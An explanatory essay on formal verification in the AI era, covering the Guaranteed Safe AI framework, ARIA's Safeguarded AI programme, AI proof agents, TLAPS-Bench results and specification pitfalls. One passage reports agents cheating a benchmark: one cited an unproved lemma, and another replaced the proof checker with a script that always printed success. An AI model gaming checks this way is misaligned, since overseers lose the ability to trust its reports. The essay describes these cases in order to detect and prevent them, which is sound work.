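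Some properties of text can be defined exactly, such as "the reply never contains this password" or "every payment request names an approved account". But ordinary code can check these before a reply leaves the system, without any proof about the network. The properties that would most justify verifying a language model are therefore largely ones that nobody can yet define exactly.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

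Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a wider framework for proving that AI systems are safe. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover all future effects that matter for safety and, where possible, err on the side of including too many.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
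- A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or, for example, a limit on the probability of harm.

The budget example has the same structure on a small scale. The actions in the TLA+ module form the world model, `WithinBudget` is the specification, and TLC is the verifier. The module describes only a few variables in a computer, but the framework also covers physical and social effects. For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would describe how the generators, power lines and customers respond to each command.

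This approach needs no formula over text, because the specification can describe what happens in the world. "The grid's voltage stays within its limits" is much easier to define than "the reply is harmless". The hard part is then building a world model that correctly predicts what each action will do.

Dickson (2024) disputes this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal verification derives conclusions from complete rules about symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rules for real situations. Dickson argues that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

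Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that proving a substance harmless to people would require a model of human biology, including molecules whose function nobody knows. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and supports using AI to write verified software but rejects the idea that this could replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

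Defenders of the framework replied that the limited past use of formal methods is weak evidence, because AI would soon make it much easier to prove theorems and build verified software. That prediction has held up well, but making proofs easier to produce does not make a world model more accurate.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better reply, which is that a world model does not have to be complete and the detail it needs depends on the specification. The model can allow impossible events as long as it also allows everything that could really happen, just as the budget module covers a language model by allowing every cost in a range. An engineer can prove that a bridge holds without modelling every atom if the assumed loads and material strengths are conservative.

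This reply works when people know which effects matter and can measure safe limits for them. It is much weaker for a new molecule or a persuasive message, where an unknown effect could matter most. Dickson's objection therefore seems decisive against proofs that an AI system will never harm anyone, but not against proofs about a power grid or a piece of software.

In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a small neural network controls a drone, and the verifier tries to prove that the flight is stable. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a number computed from the drone's state that falls as the drone approaches its target. The earlier proof that an agent stops used the falling number of remaining steps in a similar way. The best two tools settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, these problems model the drone's motion with another neural network, trained to approximate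 the physics. The proofs hold for that approximation, and only measurements can show how well it matches a real drone.

### The programme in 2026

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as industry and infrastructure. A successful demonstration would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks those guarantees.

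The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI systems had improved so quickly that building specialised ones for the programme no longer made sense. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the agency moved £18 million from training AI systems to developing verification tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient.

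The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the world model is mostly a description of software and hardware. In the tools ARIA is funding, AI agents write programs, specifications and proofs, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proofs. Nothing has to be proved about the language model, because the checker examines only what the agents produce. The programme also covers systems with neural controllers. For these, an AI system can search for a Lyapunov function or a similar certificate, which is much easier to check than to find.

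One of Dickson's concerns, that models of the real world are inaccurate, also appears in the revised plan, which calls for monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model and raise an alarm when they disagree. This monitoring is similar to trace validation, and it can reveal an error in the world model only after the error has had a visible effect. ARIA also funds research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks.

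More ambitious versions are still proposals. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model from experience, build a simplified version that a verifier can analyse, and correct it when it proves wrong. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this, such as learning a world model with a measurable error, but the paper presents the complete system as a vision.

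The Safeguarded AI programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and check.

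## The skills and labour that verification takes

Verifying the repaired budget took five kinds of work. They need different skills, and AI systems do some of them much better than others.

| Task | In the budget example | Skill it needs | What AI does in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to leave out of the formal model | Treating the payment and the write to memory as one step | Knowing how the real system can fail | Drafts formal models from code, but may omit something important |
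| Stating the property | Choosing `spent <= Limit` over `memory \in 0..Limit` | Knowing what users need | Proposes properties, some of them wrong or empty |
| Finding invariants | Adding the clauses about recorded versions and amounts | Understanding why the design works | Succeeds on some real protocols and fails on many |
| Writing the proof | Going through `Read`, `Generate` and `Commit` | Fluency in Rocq, Lean or TLAPS | Does most of it |
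| Keeping it current | Adding `Timeout` and revising the proof | Noticing when a change affects the specification | Repairs proofs, but people still decide what the new property should be |

A proof checker catches mistakes in the invariants and the proof, but not a badly chosen property or a missing detail. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything, an engineer has to decide which property to prove (memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else), which operations are indivisible, and whether the program can run out of memory. The proof can succeed even if the engineer gets one of these decisions wrong.

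### What it cost before AI

The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification, and reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years. That is roughly half a working day per line, although the total included tools that later projects could reuse.

TLA+ took much less effort to adopt than Coq. Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that colleagues at every level of seniority had learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. Most of the difference comes from the work of proof. An engineer who uses TLC, the TLA+ model checker, still has to decide what to describe and which property to check, but doesn't have to find an inductive invariant or write a proof.

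Even modest results in Rocq have taken weeks. In *ProsaBuddy*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate that proving the lemmas of one paper on real-time scheduling can take several weeks, even for people moderately familiar with the tools. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that took four person-weeks in July 2025. It showed that any transaction a blockchain accepts can still pay its fees when it runs later, a property similar to the shared budget. The company wrote the proof by hand because coding agents were not yet good at Rocq, but it would no longer be surprised if agents did over 95% of the work.

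Agents quickly got better at writing proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a compiler proof that took about 96 hours with AI, while a comparable proof had taken months by hand.

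### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far began with fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass automatically generated bytes to a library and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and the company Theorem had Claude turn these tests into proofs about compiled code.

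The project covers 239 test entry points in 123 libraries. Each theorem amounts to

```
\A input :  Size(input) < 64 MB  =>  ExitsNormally(program, input)
```

Here `program` is the compiled test and the library code it calls. `ExitsNormally` rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The program runs on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

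The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

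The theorems cover the libraries' functions only as the tests call them, so another program could call the same functions in a different order and crash. They apply to RISC-V binaries, while most servers use other processors. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still satisfies its theorem, unless the test contains an assertion that catches the error. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard.

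The programs are also single-threaded, so the theorem does not cover concurrency. Two agents could each run software with such a proof and still overspend their shared budget, because the fault comes from how their steps interleave.

Much of the saving in human labour came from the choice of property. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, and the fuzz tests already specified which functions to call. A team has to write its own specifications of who may spend from a shared budget or what an agent may do with outdated information, because no existing test suite contains them.

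More specialised properties also need more human guidance. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in the machine code of its reference implementation, including forward secrecy, which means that stealing a user's current keys does not reveal earlier messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents wrote the proofs on their own. Lean checks the proofs, which are about 6.5 million lines long, but people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

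Processor choice is becoming less of a limit on verification. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to describe formally. That project also combined AI with expert guidance.

### Writing proofs and finding invariants

The strongest evidence that AI can write difficult proofs about concurrent programs comes from Iris, the separation-logic framework. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a system called Aria that gives Claude Code one lemma at a time and lets it choose any approach. If Rocq rejects the proof, Aria returns the failing step and the remaining goal, and Claude tries again, up to 30 times.

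The AI prover Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris and all 217 in a verification of Rust's standard libraries, which include locks and shared pointers. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages. Earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight of those 318. No Rocq expert helped with any of Aria's proofs.

However, experts had already written the definitions and lemmas and arranged them so that each could build on earlier ones, so Aria only had to supply the proofs. Many of the original proofs had also been public for years, so Claude may have seen them in training. A further test used 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported from the Rocq version of Iris to the Lean version. This reduces the concern but does not remove it, because proofs of the Rocq versions already existed.

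*TLAPS-Bench* gives agents less help. It supplies a TLA+ specification and a property, removes any existing helper lemmas, and leaves the agent to find its own invariants. The evaluation used 70 properties from 12 specifications. A property counted as proved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the results at the highest reasoning setting:

| Language model | Properties proved | Cost of all three attempts | Total running time |
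|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 of 70 | $329 | 99 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 70 | $1,086 | 67 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 of 70 | $5,602 | 875 hours |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 of 70 | $31 | 88 hours |

GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $11 per proved property, including the cost of failed attempts. It proved all 15 properties of a protocol that keeps processors' caches consistent, including some liveness properties. For etcd's version of Raft, it proved that a term has at most one leader, but not that committed log entries stay consistent and are not lost. The researchers remove properties that agents prove easily, so the 44% success rate understates how often agents succeed on ordinary specifications.

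Of 2,068 failed attempts, 1,455 were incomplete. In these, the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had proved some helper lemmas without connecting them to the property. In another 537, the agent gave the entire theorem to an automatic solver without breaking it into manageable parts.

The ZooKeeper proof shows how much work a good invariant can save. The task was to prove that servers never have two active leaders in the same period. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines about message queues, transactions and synchronisation, and used up its allowance without completing the proof. GPT-6 Astra completed it by treating recorded votes and supporting messages still in transit as one kind of claim, since both count as support for a leader, and showing that every action preserves those claims.

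The contrast with Aria suggests that finding invariants is now harder for AI than writing proofs, though the two projects used different language models and proof systems. Human guidance helps, as in the Antithesis project on two Raft libraries. The proofs in that project covered agreement between servers' logs. The specifications in that project could also be revised, whereas an agent in *TLAPS-Bench* may not change the one it receives.

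### Drafting the specification

Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (*TLA-Prover*, 2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter language model to write TLA+ specifications from English descriptions. On 30 test problems, 9 of its specifications (30%) passed TLC. The average for 25 open-weight models without this training was 8.6%. These models are small by current standards. The leading models now write almost flawless TLA+ syntax, but on SysMoBench their specifications matched real code less than half the time.

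In other languages too, a statement can compile without meaning what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean but captured the intended meaning in only 60.5%. In another study they cite, language models wrote Verus specifications that left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones. When language models judged those specifications, they missed a quarter of the failures.

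Specifications written by people contain errors too. *TLAPS-Bench* reports 46 problems in the specifications collected for it, most of which had already been extensively model-checked. In a specification of MongoDB's transactions, an agent found that a transaction could use two routers with different read times and so see an inconsistent snapshot. Earlier checks could not have found this fault because they used only one router. An attempted proof can therefore be useful even if it fails.

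### A valid proof of a false claim

FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, tests whether AI systems translate mathematical statements faithfully, including false ones. One false statement was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Tolmach and Klaus reproduce a translation into Lean by a system called Kimina:

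```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes `x` a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, none of which is 5. The hypothesis `h` can therefore never be true. Anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, so Lean would accept a proof that the result is 51 and also a proof that it is 52.

Every specially trained translator tested on the benchmark made such silent changes. The translators that were best at translating true statements made these changes most often, perhaps because they had learned to produce provable statements.

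The same mistake could easily occur in the budget. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that an overdrawn budget blocks all further payments, and so writes a theorem that assumes `memory s < 0`. The Rocq version stores `memory` as a natural number, which is never negative, so the theorem would hold even if the software never blocked a payment.

### Checking proofs that nobody reads

The simplest check is an axiom audit, such as Rocq's `Print Assumptions`. *TLAPS-Bench* needs a similar audit for TLA+ because agents have tried to cheat. One agent cited a helper lemma whose proof it had omitted. Another replaced the proof checker with a script that always printed a success message. The benchmark therefore traces every lemma a proof uses, keeps the specification read-only, and repeats the final check on a clean machine. Aria also rejects new axioms, unfinished proofs and changes to lemma statements.

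The mathematician Kevin Buzzard did a similar audit of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned about 100 lines, which Buzzard inspected and found harmless.

An axiom audit would not catch the overdrawn-budget mistake, because `memory s < 0` is part of the theorem and not an axiom. A *vacuity test* would. The engineer tries to prove that the theorem's assumptions can all be true at once, which is impossible here. The engineer should also prove that the system can do something useful:

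```
Example can_spend :
  exists s, reachable 100 s /\ spent s = 60.
```

One agent that reads 100, picks 60 and commits is enough to prove `can_spend`. If an error in `step` prevented every commit, `within_budget` would still hold but `can_spend` would fail.

Introducing deliberate bugs tests whether a property can detect the faults it is meant to exclude. Spencer and colleagues alter the property itself and require TLC to find a violation. For a counter that runs from 0 to `N`, changing `count \in 0..N` to `count \in 1..N` should make TLC report a violation. An invariant that is always true, such as `TRUE`, is supposed to fail this test. The test detected one such case, in which a specification from an alternative version of their language model had passed TLC with an invariant that was effectively always true.

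However, this test is too weak for the budget. The invariant `memory \in 0..Limit` passes it despite missing overspending, because the stricter `memory \in 1..Limit` fails when the agents spend everything. Engineers can reveal the problem by introducing a bug into the system instead of changing the property. If they remove the version check from `Commit`, TLC refutes `WithinBudget` in six steps but still accepts `memory \in 0..Limit`. Engineers should choose such bugs from faults that have occurred in similar software.

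People still have to read the definitions that a proof relies on, but these can be short. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) verify a processor whose cores start some instructions before earlier ones have finished. Their theorem, checked in Rocq, establishes that any program on any number of cores still behaves only as the RISC-V memory rules allow. Lee and Kang designed the processor, the specifications and the invariants, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs. People reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions.

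Those 500 lines required unusual expertise. Other researchers had published a proof for a similar design, but their invariants were too weak to support it. Lee and Kang also ran their design on RISC-V's official tests, which could expose a definition that does not match the real instruction set. Their proof does not cover the caches and uses a simplified description of memory.

Even well-chosen definitions leave the rest of the trusted base unchecked. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use, which the proof did not cover.

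### Keeping proofs current

Suppose the team adds refunds to the budget. A has spent 60 dollars, the memory holds a balance of 40 at version 1, and B has read both the balance and the version. A refund then restores the balance to 100, but the programmer forgets to raise the version. B's commit of 30 passes the version check and writes 40 − 30 = 10, which erases the 60-dollar refund.

A proof about the code itself fails at the refund, because an agent's version can now be current while its recorded amount is not. The failure points to the fault. A proof about a separate TLA+ module is not affected when the code changes. To find the fault, somebody has to update the module, or trace validation has to record a refund and detect that the module does not allow it.

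Automatic checks on every code change reduce the first kind of maintenance. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that faster compilation made it practical to run thousands of proofs this way. An AI agent can then try to repair whatever breaks. If repairs are easy enough, a team could keep only the definitions and theorems and generate new proofs after each change. The team would still need to review any change to the theorems, because weakening a theorem is often the easiest way to make its proof succeed.

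Shared libraries cannot work this way, because other people build on their contents. According to The Next Web, Lean's main mathematical library cannot accept the Fermat proof in its present form. The library does not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers already have about 3,000 open proposals to review.

### Will verification become mainstream?

In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that language models would produce proofs with little human labour, that a proof checker would reject the models' mistakes, and that people would rather have proofs about AI-written code than review it all themselves.

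Much of this has come true. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) reports a sharp rise in interest among engineers and gives similar reasons for it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) finds the prediction hard to dispute after the past year. But Keles has little confidence in claims that a system has been verified, because people mean many different things by them.

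Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and formal models. Kleppmann expected this too, and they disagree mainly about how much it will slow adoption. That depends on how much software has properties that are easy to state. Crash freedom needs almost no new specification, and researchers agreed long ago on what Raft should guarantee. But a company's rules about which agent may act for which customer are partly written in contracts and partly known only to employees, and AI cannot prove that software follows them until somebody writes them down precisely.

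De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against program verification in 1979. They said that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read, discuss and reuse it, and that nobody would do this with long, tedious proofs about programs. Proof checkers have largely answered this objection for the proofs, but it still applies to the definitions, which gain credibility only when people read and use them.

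### An estimate for a small team

In this example, four engineers run an agent service for 200 business customers. Each customer's agents share a memory and a monthly budget of $2,000. The times below are rough guesses based on the projects described above, for a case where AI agents write most of the specifications and proofs.

| Part of the service | Tool | Person-weeks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
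| Commits to the budget and shared memory | TLA+ | 2 | The faults depend on interleaving, and two agents are enough to expose many of them |
| Scheduling, timeouts and restarts | TLA+, including liveness | 2 | Agents may wait forever, and the design is still changing |
| Comparing logs with both specifications | TLA+ | 2 | The checks above cover only the design |
| Payment rule and the code that reads amounts from text | Verus or Rocq | 1 | The code is short and stable, every payment uses it, and attackers can influence its input |
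| Separation of customers' data | A proof assistant, if the data is sensitive | 4–8 | The property compares pairs of runs and must hold for any number of customers |
| The database | Neither | 0 | The team did not write it, but should test that its conditional write is indivisible |
| Prompts, search quality and the agents' plans | Neither | 0 | Nobody can state the desired property exactly |

If two engineers each spend two and a half weeks learning TLA+, the first three rows total 11 person-weeks, or about 6% of the team's working year. At 5,000 dollars per person-week, they cost 55,000 dollars.

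The customers' budgets total $400,000 a month, so preventing one month in which agents overspend by 14% would cover the cost. For one household with a budget of $100, the same work would never pay for itself. The household could instead put the money in a prepaid account, which cannot be overdrawn no matter what the agents do.

Once TLC accepts the commit protocol, the team should also ask an agent for an inductive proof. At the prices in *TLAPS-Bench*, the computing might cost tens of dollars, and an engineer might need a day to read the definitions and try some deliberate bugs. The proof could expose faults that appear only in long runs, such as a version number that returns to zero.

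The hardest decision is whether to prove that customers' data stays separate. A proof would take four to eight weeks, plus an outside expert's time to review its definitions. The team should first consider giving each customer a separate process and database, which costs more to run but leaves much less shared code through which data could leak. A proof assistant becomes worthwhile if customers have to share those components and a single leak would be very damaging, for example because the agents handle medical records.
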